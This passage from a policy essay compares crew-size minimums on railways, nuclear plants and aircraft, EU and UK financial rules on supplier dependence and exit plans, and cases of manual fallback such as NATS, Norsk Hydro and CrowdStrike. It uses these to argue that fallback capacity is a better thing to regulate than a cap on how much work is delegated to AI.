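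There is much less evidence from accidents. When the agency first proposed a crew rule in 2016, it conceded that it had no reliable statistics on whether one-person crews were more or less safe. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, and a federal appeals court overturned the withdrawal in 2021. Supporters of the rule often cite Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, where a runaway oil train killed 47 people in 2013. The lone engineer had parked it for the night with too few handbrakes set. A second person might have noticed, but Canadian investigators could not conclude that the one-person crew had contributed to the accident.

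The Association of American Railroads called the rule "unfounded and unnecessary", as Lassen (2024) reports in *FRA issues rule requiring two-person train crews (updated)*. Freight companies also warned that higher costs would push goods onto trucks, which would worsen air quality and public safety, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Train Crew Size Safety Requirements (New Technology and Automated Operations)*. This effect is plausible, and it resembles the harm of keeping safe robotaxis off the road. Its size depends on how much a second wage adds to the price of moving each tonne of freight, an amount that shrinks as trains get longer. Railroads challenged the rule in court, but the two-person minimum remains in the federal code, according to the code's online edition, the eCFR.

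Because the rule counts people per train, a railroad can still reduce its staff. If it joins two trains of 100 wagons into one of 200, it needs two people instead of four to move the same freight. A fixed minimum of 30 officers in an office that used AI would have the same problem, because it would not rise with the caseload. If the number of claims doubled, each officer would have to cover twice as many in an outage. Setting the minimum per 1,000 claims would prevent this.

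Metro trains can sometimes run with nobody on board. Paris opened a driverless line in 1998 and finished converting its oldest line in 2012, and Copenhagen's metro has been driverless since 2002. These trains run on closed tracks, a control room monitors them, and staff can reach a stalled train fairly quickly. Freight trains often cross public roads and may stop many miles from help. However, the mining company Rio Tinto has run long iron-ore trains without drivers since 2019 in a sparsely populated part of Western Australia. The number of people a train needs therefore depends on its surroundings, who can reach it, and the quality of its automation.

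### How NuScale got a smaller control-room crew

American nuclear plants have more detailed crew minimums. A table in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule 10 CFR 50.54(m) sets the minimum number of licensed people on each shift. A plant with one running reactor needs two senior operators and two operators. A plant running two reactors from the same control room needs two senior operators and three operators. Whenever a reactor is running, a senior operator must be in the control room and another licensed person must be at the controls.

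The Commission also requires licensed operators to stay in practice, so a plant can't fill its minimum crew with people who qualified long ago and have done other work since. To keep a licence active, an operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts each quarter. Operators must also pass regular examinations, including an operating test every year.

NuScale, an American company, designed a plant with twelve small reactors and a single control room. The table did not cover this design, because it includes at most three reactors at a site and two per control room. If each reactor had needed the crew of a single-reactor plant, the plant would have needed 48 licensed people on every shift.

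NuScale instead based its case on the work operators would have to do. Its analysts listed the tasks in normal running and in emergencies, and estimated how long each would take and how many could fall due at once. They then put crews through the most demanding combinations on a control room simulator, and checked whether the crews finished in time, kept track of the plant's condition and had a tolerable workload. The design helped because the reactors can shut down and cool themselves without operator action in the accidents the plant must withstand. The Commission accepted a crew of six for the twelve reactors when it reviewed the design in 2020, and approved a staffing plan with three a year later.

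No NuScale plant has yet operated in the United States, and the company's first project there, for a group of utilities in Utah, ended in 2023. The case for three operators therefore rests on analysis and on simulator trials with crews who had just trained for them. Those crews might do worse after ten uneventful years. Annual tests should reveal some of that decline if they include situations as demanding as those in the trials.

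The Commission has proposed to make NuScale's route the normal one. Its draft of Part 53, a licensing framework for reactors of any type published in October 2024, replaces the table with a staffing plan that each applicant must justify by analysing the operators' tasks. At plants that can deal with accidents without operators, the company could train and examine its own staff under an approved programme, in place of individual licences from the Commission. That would save money, but it would also give the company, which pays for the staff, more control over the test of their competence.

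### Who has to prove that fewer people are enough

A regulator can set a minimum crew size as a fixed number, such as two people per train, or require each operator to demonstrate how many people it needs. The regulator has to justify a fixed number only once, when it adopts the rule, and anyone who later wants a smaller crew must get the rule changed or obtain an exemption. If operators must demonstrate what they need, each has to prove its case for its own design, and the regulator needs enough expertise to find the weak points. Before 2024, American freight railways had no general federal minimum of either kind, so a railroad could cut its crews first and the regulator would have had to find any harm afterwards.

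This allocation matters because accident statistics can rarely settle the question. Suppose that a two-pilot airliner has a fatal accident once in five million flights. To be 95 per cent confident that flights with one pilot in cruise were no more dangerous, a regulator would need about 15 million of them without a fatal accident. Nobody will allow that many flights just to test whether they are safe. Whichever side had to prove its case from accident figures would therefore fail, whether it was a union arguing that smaller crews are harmful or a manufacturer arguing that they are safe.

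The party with the burden of proof will therefore usually lose unless the regulator accepts other evidence. EASA places the burden on those who want the change, since its rulemaking task requires an equivalent or higher level of safety. NuScale met its burden with task analysis and simulator trials. The evidence for solo cruise was insufficient, partly because the manufacturers had not shared their designs. A comparable test for the benefits office would be a timed trial in which a smaller staff decided difficult claims without the AI system.

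Regulators can withdraw permission to fly with a smaller crew when its conditions are no longer met. For about 40 years the FAA let trained pilots fly certain Cessna Citation business jets alone, although it had certified those aircraft for two pilots. On 28 September 2026 it announced the end of these exemptions. *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* (Comoglio, 2026) reports that the change affects roughly 1,250 aircraft. *FAA Ends Single-Pilot Exemptions for Certain Cessna Citation CE-500 Aircraft* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that a review begun in 2024 had found incomplete training records, improper checks and falsified records. Of the 14 holders of one type of exemption, 13 lost it or could not renew it.

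The FAA also found that, among flights with one pilot, these jets had about twice the accident rate of Citations certified under the rules for smaller aircraft. This suggests that flying alone is riskier in an aircraft designed for two. The comparison doesn't measure how much a second pilot would have helped, because both groups had only one, and the FAA had to make assumptions about how many pilots were on board. The clearer lesson is that supervision failed. An inspector can quickly count two pilots, but confirming that one is enough requires checking the training, the examiners and the paperwork for decades.

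### Floors that outlast their reasons

Critics say that staffing floors protect jobs long after the work has gone, as happened with firemen on American railroads. Firemen tended the boiler on steam locomotives. Diesel locomotives have no such boiler, but union agreements and "full-crew" laws in some states kept firemen on many of them for decades. In 1963 an arbitration board allowed railroads to eliminate about 90 per cent of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service.

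American rules once also required a flight engineer on any aircraft above 80,000 pounds, with weight as a crude proxy for complexity. In the 1960s the FAA switched to assessing the crew's workload on each type of aircraft, and in 1981 a presidential task force found that a third crew member would not make the new two-pilot jets safer. Flying became safer over the following decades. Better engines, warning systems and training may explain that, but the record does not support the prediction that two pilots would be too few.

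Freight railways in much of Europe commonly use a single driver, which is similar evidence against requiring at least two crew members. But their trains are usually less than half a mile long, so a driver who has to inspect one is back within half an hour. The comparison is therefore much better evidence about short American trains than about three-mile ones.

Workers whose jobs depend on a minimum crew often defend it, and the employers who pay them often oppose it, but these interests don't make either side's argument wrong. Pilots' unions have an obvious stake in the two-pilot rule, but the simulator studies still found tasks that nobody else on board could take over. A minimum crew can also help in emergencies that nobody considered when setting it. On 30 September 2026 an altercation on the flight deck of a flydubai airliner injured both the captain and the first officer, and off-duty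 crew travelling on the flight secured the aircraft. No rule required them to be there, and requiring a spare crew on every short flight would be very expensive.

Regulators can correct a crew minimum if they review it. After a Germanwings co-pilot locked out his captain and deliberately crashed an airliner in March 2015, killing 150 people, EASA recommended that two people be in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant would enter when a pilot left. In 2016 it relaxed the recommendation and let airlines decide after assessing their own risks. The measure was advisory, which made it easier to relax than a law that protects thousands of jobs.

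A legislature could build such a review into a staffing floor for offices that use AI, but the review's design would again determine who has to prove what. If the floor expires after five years, the regulator must gather evidence to renew it, and an office that expects it to lapse may stop training people well before then. If the floor stays in force until an office shows that fewer people can do the work, the office must gather the evidence, and it needs skilled staff to run the trial.

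## Limits on dependence in financial regulation

Bank supervisors examine whether a bank could carry on if its software or the software's supplier failed. Much of their attention therefore goes to outsourcing, which means paying an outside supplier to do work that the bank would otherwise do itself. They set no minimum number of staff for a loan department, and a bank may let software approve every card payment.

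Concentration risk is the danger that too much depends on one supplier, either within a bank or across the sector. An exit plan sets out how a bank would leave a supplier and who would do the work afterwards. The benefits office had no exit plan, so its vendor knew that nobody could switch the system off. An impact tolerance is the longest disruption a firm may allow for an important service, such as two days without outgoing payments.

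### The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since January 2025. It covers information and communication technology (ICT), including AI that a firm buys as a service. According to *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows* (Walker, 2026), suppliers caused a third of the ICT failures in the first annual report under the act.

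The act requires each firm to keep a register of all its contracts for ICT services and to mark those that support a critical or important function. The firm must report new contracts to its supervisor at least once a year and provide the full register on request. It must also tell the supervisor in good time about any planned contract for a critical or important function.

Before signing such a contract, the firm must assess concentration risk by considering whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already relies on it, or on a closely connected supplier, for other critical functions. The firm must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives and examine long chains of subcontractors. It may still sign, because these provisions do not cap the share of its work that one supplier may do.

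For critical functions, the firm also needs an exit plan that it has "sufficiently tested" and reviews periodically. It must be able to leave the supplier without disrupting its business or harming the quality of its service. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the work and data to another supplier or back in-house. The contract must require the old supplier to keep working during an adequate transition period.

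The EU's three financial supervisory authorities directly oversee the technology suppliers most important to financial firms. They published their first list, of 19 suppliers, on 18 November 2025, after collecting data from firms' registers (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, SAP and Deutsche Telekom (PayTechLaw, *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers*, 2025). It also includes data centres, network operators and suppliers of specialised financial technology (Morgan Lewis, *DORA*, 2025).

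One of the authorities acts as lead overseer for each supplier on the list. It can demand documents, carry out inspections and recommend changes, including changes to contract terms that would create a single point of failure. A supplier that withholds information, obstructs an inspection or fails to report what it has done about a recommendation faces a daily penalty of up to 1 per cent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For a company with a turnover of €200 billion a year, the maximum is about €5.5 million a day, or about €1 billion over six months.

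The penalty does not apply to a supplier that openly reports rejecting a recommendation. National supervisors can then, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. Inspections outside the EU need the supplier's consent, and the foreign authority must not object. Clancy and Pielichata (2026) reported in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* that regulators' control over cloud providers could remain limited even though the list includes some EU subsidiaries.

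### Impact tolerances and critical third parties in the UK

British regulators base their rules on the services that customers receive. Since March 2022, banks, insurers and other large financial firms have had to identify their important business services, set an impact tolerance for each and test whether they can stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. They had until 31 March 2025 to ensure that they could. Each firm sets its own tolerances and has to justify them to the regulator.

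An office can convert an impact tolerance into a minimum number of staff. Suppose the benefits office receives 60 urgent claims a day and decides that none may wait more than ten working days. At the old pace, an officer decides 2.4 claims a day, so the office needs 25 officers to keep up during a long outage. Eight officers could decide only 19 a day and would breach the tolerance by the end of the third week. This calculation gives the office a reason to choose a particular staffing floor, which a cap of 70 per cent does not.

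But a limit on waiting times does nothing about a system that works on schedule but refuses valid claims. The office would also need a limit on errors and a way to find them.

British regulators have also punished poor control of a supplier. When TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform in 2018, many of them could not use their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The next year they fined its former chief information officer £81,620 for failing to ensure the bank managed its outsourcing properly. Both fines were for conduct that predated the impact-tolerance rules, but the second is a precedent for holding an executive responsible for a system run by a supplier.

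The British counterpart to the EU's list began in 2021, when the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that reliance on a few cloud and other providers was a growing risk to financial stability (HM Treasury, 2024). Parliament created powers over "critical third parties" in 2023, and the regulators' rules came into force on 1 January 2025.

The Treasury first used its power to designate suppliers in July 2026, naming companies from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups, which came under oversight on 13 July (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). On 17 November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026).

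The regulators oversee only these companies' systemic services to the financial sector. Linklaters' *UK designates four tech firms as critical to financial system* (2026) reports that the companies must submit annual self-assessments. The law does not limit how many suppliers the Treasury may designate, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System* (2026), but Wraight reports that the government expects the number to stay small. In the UK and the EU, banks remain responsible for managing their own suppliers.

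Neither regime restricts what a bank automates with software it builds itself. A bank that replaced all its loan officers with its own AI model would have no outside supplier to leave, and no loan officers to take the work back. An equivalent of the exit plan for delegation to AI would have to cover the bank's own systems too.

### A limit on lending to one borrower

Banking has numerical limits on financial dependence. Under an international standard in force since 2019, a bank may not have more than 25 per cent of its core capital at risk with any one borrower or other party that owes it money. Core capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. The limit is 15 per cent between the largest global banks, and some exposures, such as those to governments, are exempt.

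A bank with €10 billion of core capital can therefore risk at most €2.5 billion on one counterparty. If the counterparty repays nothing, the bank still has €7.5 billion. The limit is the same for a counterparty that has never missed a payment as for a doubtful one, because the bank's judgement of who is safe may be wrong. An institution choosing an AI system with an excellent record may similarly misjudge how safe it is.

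The bank must also add together counterparties that would probably fail together, such as a parent company and its subsidiaries. A similar rule for AI would have to group tools by their underlying model as well as by supplier. Suppose a bank buys six tools from six suppliers, and each tool settles 10 per cent of the bank's customer requests. If four of the tools are built on the same model, that model settles 40 per cent of the requests, although each supplier accounts for only 10 per cent.

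It is harder to decide what to compare the 40 per cent with. Capital is a natural measure for loans because both are sums of money and capital covers losses on loans. The nearest equivalent for delegation is fallback capacity, the volume of work that people could handle at acceptable quality if the system stopped. A limit based on fallback capacity would allow one model to make only as many decisions as people and independent systems could take over. The limit would tighten when experienced staff left, but only if the institution measured what the remaining staff could actually do.

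### The output floor

Banking regulation also sets a numerical limit on how far a bank may rely on its own models. Regulators require banks to hold capital in proportion to their risk-weighted assets, in which a safe loan counts for less than a risky one. A bank can use standard weights set by regulators or, with permission, calculate its own with internal models. Banks using models often arrived at very different weights for similar loans, and lower weights let them hold less capital.

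In December 2017 the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, agreed an "output floor" of 72.5 per cent. A bank that uses models must also do the standard calculation, and then count

risk-weighted assets = the larger of (model result) and (floor × standard result)

Suppose a bank's risk-weighted assets are €60 billion under the standard method and €34 billion under its own models. The full floor is 72.5 per cent of €60 billion, or €43.5 billion, so the bank must use that figure. If it needs capital equal to 10 per cent of risk-weighted assets, its requirement rises from €3.4 billion to €4.35 billion. The EU is raising the floor gradually, and the table shows the effect on this bank if its loans stay the same.

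| Year | EU floor | Floor × standard result | Amount the bank counts | Capital at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 55% | €33.0bn | €34.0bn | €3.40bn |
| 2027 | 60% | €36.0bn | €36.0bn | €3.60bn |
| 2028 | 65% | €39.0bn | €39.0bn | €3.90bn |
| 2029 | 70% | €42.0bn | €42.0bn | €4.20bn |
| 2030 | 72.5% | €43.5bn | €43.5bn | €4.35bn |

EU law also eases the standard calculation for some mortgages and for companies without credit ratings, in some cases until the end of 2032. The UK postponed its floor by a year to see what the United States would do. It now plans to introduce the floor at 60 per cent on 1 January 2027 and raise it to 72.5 per cent in 2030. American regulators proposed new capital rules in 2023 but never adopted that version. However, a 2010 law already stops large banks from using models to reduce their capital requirements below the general standard. Canada raised its floor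 faster than the EU, to 67.5 per cent, and in February 2025 postponed further increases indefinitely.

A figure agreed in 2017 will not apply fully in the EU and the UK until 2030, and governments have watched one another throughout. A cap on delegation would probably meet the same resistance from firms that compete abroad.

The floor limits how far the models' combined result can fall below that of a simpler rule, though models can still rate every loan. Nobody then has to establish whether a person or a machine really decided each case. A benefits authority could copy the idea by running a published set of eligibility rules alongside its AI system. Suppose the rules would award €500 million on a year's claims, and the authority sets the floor at 90 per cent of that, or €450 million. A faulty update that cut the AI system's awards to €425 million would breach the floor, even if officers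 had signed every refusal.

Such a floor applies to a total, so errors can cancel out. A system that wrongly refused disabled claimants and overpaid others by the same amount would meet it. More importantly, the authority needs a standard calculation that people trust. One may be possible for benefits that depend on age, residence and income, but there is no agreed formula for deciding whom to hire or how to read a scan.

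Even in banking, the standard is crude enough to distort decisions. Two mortgages might each count as €20,000 under the standard weights, while the bank's model counts the safer one as €8,000 and the riskier one as €14,000. Once the floor binds, each adds €14,500, so the safer loan no longer requires less capital, and the bank has a reason to prefer the riskier one, which pays more interest. A poor standard for AI decisions could likewise push an institution to override the system when it was right.

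### Shared dependence on a few AI models

If many banks rent the same AI model, an outage can stop them all at once. Even when the model is running normally, it can lead them to misjudge the same loans, and changing suppliers won't help if the new model makes the same mistakes. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee discussed both dangers in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (April 2025). A register of contracts can reveal the risk of a shared outage, but to find shared mistakes, supervisors would have to give different banks' systems the same test cases and compare the answers.

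The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, named dependence on a few AI suppliers as a vulnerability in November 2024. In a follow-up report in October 2025, the FSB found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked consistent data. It suggested indicators of how critical, concentrated and replaceable AI suppliers are.

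In a 2024 UK survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most-named suppliers of AI models made up 44 per cent of all those named, up from 18 per cent in 2022. Firms said that 55 per cent of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making, but only 2 per cent were fully autonomous. The last two percentages count uses rather than decisions, and one use can settle millions of payments.

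Pressure for direct supervision of AI companies grew in 2026. In January the House of Commons Treasury Committee said the government must designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of the year, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) reports that the committee later welcomed the first four designations and said specific AI firms might need to follow. Those four did not include OpenAI or Anthropic.

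On 31 July 2026, the EU's supervisory authorities issued a statement on the ICT risks of the most advanced AI models. It sets out what supervisors expect of financial firms and places no new legal duties on AI suppliers, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And DORA* (2026). Reuters' *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say* reports that, as of 2 December, the EU's list had no company that supplies only AI. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said AI companies were interested in joining and likely to meet the criteria in future. Patricia Dunne of Ireland's central bank expected one on the list "sooner rather than later".

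The FSB's reports and the Treasury Committee's recommendation on designation call for better information and closer supervision, but they do not propose a cap on the share of banks, or of banking decisions, that may depend on one model. Such a cap would be hard to set while supervisors lack comparable data. It would also be hard to apply to individual banks, because each could look well diversified while the whole sector relied on the same two or three models.

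### Exit plans with no exit

Registers and exit tests could be applied to AI delegation without agreement on how to measure the delegated share. An agency can list its AI systems, mark those that settle important decisions and try to run a service without one of them. The usual objection is that an organisation may write an exit plan it cannot carry out. DORA's text gives this objection some support. It requires firms to identify alternatives and plan exits for every critical function, even where they rely on a supplier that regulators have designated as critical. One criterion for that designation is the "lack of real alternatives, even partial".

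A plan that works for one bank can also fail when every bank needs it at once. Suppose three suppliers serve 40, 30 and 30 per cent of a market, and each could take on 15 per cent more work than it has. If the largest stops, the other two can absorb only nine of its 40 percentage points. Even if each of its customers has a credible plan to move, more than three quarters of their work would be left without a supplier. The risk isn't remote. Reuters reports that a Google Cloud outage hit several European financial firms for hours in October 2026 and that a Microsoft outage lasted 24 hours the next month.

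An institution that moves to another AI model has to transfer its files and check the new model's decisions before relying on them, much as banks must try out a risk model for a period before using it to set capital. Staff who have learned which claims the old model gets wrong also have to learn which ones the new model gets wrong.

A demanding test would at least show how bad the situation is. Managers can pass a discussion exercise by knowing whom to call. If the benefits office instead sent a random 5 per cent of claims to the proposed alternative for a month, it would learn how long they took and how many errors occurred. That is about 250 claims, enough to reveal frequent errors but not rare ones. The office would still have to work out whether the alternative could handle all the claims, which would be 20 times as many.

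Ordering an institution to stop using its system after a failed test comes too late if hardly any staff are left, as does withdrawing its licence. DORA's requirement to give notice of planned contracts for critical functions suggests that regulators could act earlier, before delegation increases. A regulator could refuse any increase until the institution had passed an exit test at its present level of delegation. The cap on delegation would then rise as the institution proved it could take work back, and the regulator would not have to choose a percentage for every institution.

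Unlike the work of a bank's cloud data centre, decisions such as those on benefit claims can also be made by people, if the office still employs enough of them and they have kept in practice. Bringing the work back in-house is then a workable exit even when every AI supplier is down, and a live test would show how much of it the staff can handle.

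## Returning to manual operation when automation fails

When an automated system stops, an institution can continue by hand only if it has trained people, procedures, usable data, equipment, legal authority and time. It needs all six for delegation to be reversible, meaning that it can take the function back within a tolerable time and at a tolerable cost. For example, officers who know the law can't decide a claim if the file exists only inside the failed system.

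Staff who take over from a failed system need the legal authority to make its decisions, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a law lets the benefits office's system decide ordinary claims, and the office has withdrawn its officers' power to approve payments. If the system failed, even a skilled officer with the claimant's file couldn't issue a valid decision.

| Requirement | What the benefits office needs | How an inspector could check |
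|---|---|---|
| Trained people | Officers who have recently decided claims from the file | Time them on claims without the system's help |
| Procedures | Current written instructions for each kind of claim | Ask an officer to decide a claim from the instructions alone |
| Usable data | Files that people can open when the system is down | Disconnect the system and open a random sample |
| Equipment | Enough terminals, telephones and printers | Count them and compare with the number of officers |
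| Legal authority | Officers with the power to sign decisions and payments | Read the law and the officers' terms of appointment |
| Time | A handover that is shorter than claimants can wait | Measure it in a drill |

### What 200 people can take over

Suppose a larger office settles 50,000 cases a day automatically and keeps 200 trained staff. They work seven hours a day and need ten minutes per case, so each can settle 42 cases a day. The office's fallback capacity, as a share of its normal work, is

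fallback share = (people × cases per person per day) / (cases arriving per day)

The 200 people can settle 8,400 cases a day, or about 17 per cent of each day's new cases. After a three-day outage, 124,800 cases are waiting. If the system can then handle only each day's new cases, the staff need another 15 working days to clear the backlog. To settle 40 per cent of new cases during an outage, the office would need about 476 people.

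These figures assume that all staff are at work and fully practised. If a quarter of them are away and the rest need 15 minutes per case, they can settle only 4,200 cases a day, or 8 per cent. With only 60 working terminals, even 200 fully practised people could settle just 2,520 a day.

The share of cases an office delegates to AI is a poor predictor of how well it would cope if the automation failed. The table compares three offices that each receive 50,000 cases a day.

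| How the office works | Delegated share | Share it can settle in an outage |
|---|---|---|
| The system settles everything, and 476 trained people do other work from which they can return | 100% | 40% |
| The system settles 60%, and 476 people decide the rest from separate files | 60% | 40% |
| The system settles 30%, and people decide the rest but can open files only through the system | 30% | 0% |

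A 70 per cent cap would forbid the first arrangement and allow the one that fails completely. If the regulator wants to keep the service going, fallback capacity is the better thing to regulate. It is also easier to measure, because an inspector can switch the system off and count the cases that people settle, without working out who really decided each case while it was on.

A cap might protect people's influence over outcomes in normal times as well as fallback capacity, and the 476 people in the fully automated office provide only the fallback capacity. An office could also claim a reserve that it shares with others. If ten offices count on the same 476 people and all use the same supplier, a failure at that supplier will leave each office with about 48.

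### Seven terminals for British airspace

On 28 August 2023, software failed at NATS, the company that runs British air traffic control. The software converts airlines' flight plans into a form that controllers' systems can read. It had received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris containing the code DVL, which stands for both Deauville in France and Devil's Lake in North Dakota. It confused the two, calculated that the aircraft would leave British airspace before entering it, and shut down. The backup system processed the plan the same way and also shut down, all within about 20 seconds.

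Staff then had to enter plans by hand. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), they could process about 60 an hour, while the software typically handled 700 to 800 at busy times. The main control centre had seven terminals for this work, because staff normally used them only to correct the few plans that the software rejected. At the same rate per terminal, keeping up with 800 plans an hour would have taken about 93 terminals and the people to staff them. A second control centre, at Prestwick, had terminals too, but nobody had trained its staff to enter full plans.

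NATS limited the number of flights to what its controllers could handle safely, and the review found no safety incidents caused directly by the failure. NATS reports that about 75 per cent of planned flights operated that day. This was far more than 8 per cent, partly because automatic processing was out for only six hours and airlines could delay flights instead of cancelling them. But the backlog of passengers lasted for the rest of the week. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million in total.

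People did most of this work by hand until 2004, but by 2023 NATS had only enough staff and terminals to make corrections. It relied on a backup computer instead of manual capacity, but the backup had the same fault as the main computer, so it didn't help. An office that keeps a second copy of its AI model in reserve would have the same weakness.

### Manual switches and returning pensioners

Ukraine's electricity companies recovered quickly from a cyberattack because they could still operate their equipment by hand. On 23 December 2015, attackers took remote control of systems at three regional companies and opened circuit breakers, cutting off power to about 225,000 customers. Fairley explains in *Unplugging From Digital Controls to Safeguard Power Grids* that the companies sent engineers to substations to work the switches manually, and most affected areas regained power within six hours.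 Paul Stockton, a former US defence official, told FCW (2016) that Ukraine still had "old-fashioned grid control mechanisms and the people to operate them".

Customers got their electricity back, but normal operation took much longer to return. The attackers had wiped computers and disabled devices that linked the substations to the control rooms. Some two months later the companies were still working under constraints, according to *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an account by the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, based on interviews with company staff.

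Ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, struck the Norwegian aluminium producer Norsk Hydro on 19 March 2019. Briggs (2019), in *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*, reports that retired employees who knew the old paper system volunteered to return. Microsoft, which helped with the recovery, published that account. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, Halvor Molland, a senior vice president, explained that some machines had been so thoroughly automated that nobody in the workforce had experience of running them by hand.

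Data mattered as much as skill. The factories' machines were not directly connected to the company's computer network, so most could keep running, but staff had lost their customer lists and order books. At one Belgian plant, a sales manager who distrusted the computers had printed every order each Monday and kept the printouts in a ring binder. That plant worked almost normally, while colleagues elsewhere searched wastepaper baskets for printed orders. BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes another plant that found old computers in storage, used them to print order forms, and had its sales staff carry the paper to the factory floor.

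Production recovered unevenly. On 22 March, Hydro (2019) reported that Extruded Solutions, the division that shapes aluminium into finished profiles, was running at about 50 per cent of normal capacity. Four days later, it reported that three of the division's four units were at 70 to 80 per cent, but that the fourth, Building Systems, was almost at a standstill. According to Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 28*, the three units had reached 80 to 85 per cent and Building Systems 40 to 50 per cent. Other divisions stayed close to normal by using what Hydro called "work-intensive workarounds and manual procedures".

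Most of the company still had to manage without its usual computer systems for six to eight weeks. Hydro estimated the cost for the year at 650 to 750 million kroner, and the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority later put documented losses above 800 million. Molland concluded that automation had gone too far in some factories, where "a few too many buttons are removed", and that it made sense to put back some manual controls.

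Regulation protected Hydro's power plants from the attack. Norwegian emergency rules require hydropower plants to keep their control systems separate from a company's general computer network. This separation helps plants keep operating when another system fails, without limiting how much of the work machines may do. An inspector can check it by tracing the connections.

### Skilled staff without their records

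Although hospitals delegate few decisions to computers, they can lose much of their service when the computers stop. Doctors and nurses still know how to treat patients, but they lack the patients' histories, test results and scans.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed computers around the world. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) checked from outside whether American hospitals' internet services were responding, and detected disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals with available data. Of the 1,098 services affected, it classed 239 as directly relevant to patient care, including access to health records, imaging and fetal monitoring. Most of the disruptions timed by scanning network addresses ended within six hours, but 8 per cent lasted more than 48 hours. Technicians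 had to work on each affected computer directly because they could not install the repair over the internet.

Patients didn't necessarily receive worse care when a service was unresponsive, since the hospital may have had a workaround not visible from outside. But Tully and colleagues note that hospitals often prepare poorly for working without their systems, and that working without them is associated with more medical errors.

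Outages caused by cyberattacks usually last longer. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption* reports that hospitals that have to use downtime procedures after a successful attack do so for more than 24 days on average, at an average cost of $10 million. Paper forms that work for one night may not work for three weeks, because staff have to find earlier notes, carry results between departments and later type everything back in. *Cybersecurity as it relates to perfusion* reports that the 2017 WannaCry attack led to almost 20,000 cancelled appointments at British hospitals and cost them £92 million.

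These figures measure lost service and money, not harm to patients. A hospital whose systems fail can divert ambulances to its neighbours, but only if their systems are still working. The CrowdStrike update disrupted hundreds of hospitals on the same day.

### When the AI service fails

None of those failures began in an AI system, but AI services now have outages too. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems one Thursday morning in 2026, which the companies' status pages confirmed, according to RTTNews' *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026). Microsoft's cloud service was also failing, which led to speculation about a shared cause. Gândul's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini și Grok au avut probleme* reports complaints from more than 70 countries, including some about Google's Gemini. An office that planned to switch to ChatGPT if Claude failed would have found problems with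 both.

Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026) reports that the internet-measurement company Ookla analyzed American users' complaints and counted 51 major disruption days across the leading AI services in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a year earlier. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Ookla counted a day as a major disruption when complaints exceeded ten times a service's normal daily volume, so the figures depend on how readily users complain and don't measure hours of downtime or work lost.

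People who use AI as an assistant may cope well without it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a call-centre study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which workers handled chats faster during outages of their AI assistant than before they first used it, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) studies programmers who lost access to ChatGPT when Italy suddenly banned it in 2023. *Beyond Code* (2025) summarises the results: the quantity and quality of their work did not change significantly overall, and less experienced programmers did better without it.

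These results are evidence against the fear that any reliance on AI leaves people helpless. But the call-centre workers were still talking to customers themselves, and the Italian programmers had had ChatGPT for only about four months before the ban. The benefits office would be in a similar position in its second year, when officers still decided every claim. By the eighth year it would be much closer to the Norsk Hydro plants where no employee had ever run the machines by hand.

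### Drills and planned downtime

A drill can show which of the six requirements is missing before the automation fails. Talking through the plan is a weak test, so an office should also run partial drills, in which people handle some live cases without the system. Only a full drill, with the system switched off, shows whether, for example, the telephone list or the door locks depend on it.

In the office with 50,000 cases a day, having people handle a random 5 per cent would occupy about 60 staff for a day and cost roughly €17,000 at €40 an hour. Switching the system off for a day would occupy all 200 staff, cost €56,000 and leave 41,600 cases waiting. The office could reduce the harm by choosing a quiet day and settling urgent cases first, but it would learn less about how it would cope with a failure on a busy day. Hospitals face the same trade-off when they take record systems down for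 upgrades. Planned downtime of a few hours at night gives staff practice with paper forms, but it is a weak test of whether they could manage for 24 days.

The evidence that drills work comes mostly from the accounts of organisations that have been through a crisis. Norsk Hydro had rehearsed a cyberattack and had detailed plans, which its managers say helped them mobilise quickly, though they admit they had never imagined an attack as large as the one they faced. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) advised electricity companies to rehearse cutting off remote access and to train for varied scenarios, since the next attacker might behave differently. CISA added that plans should assume the control system is actively working against safe operation.

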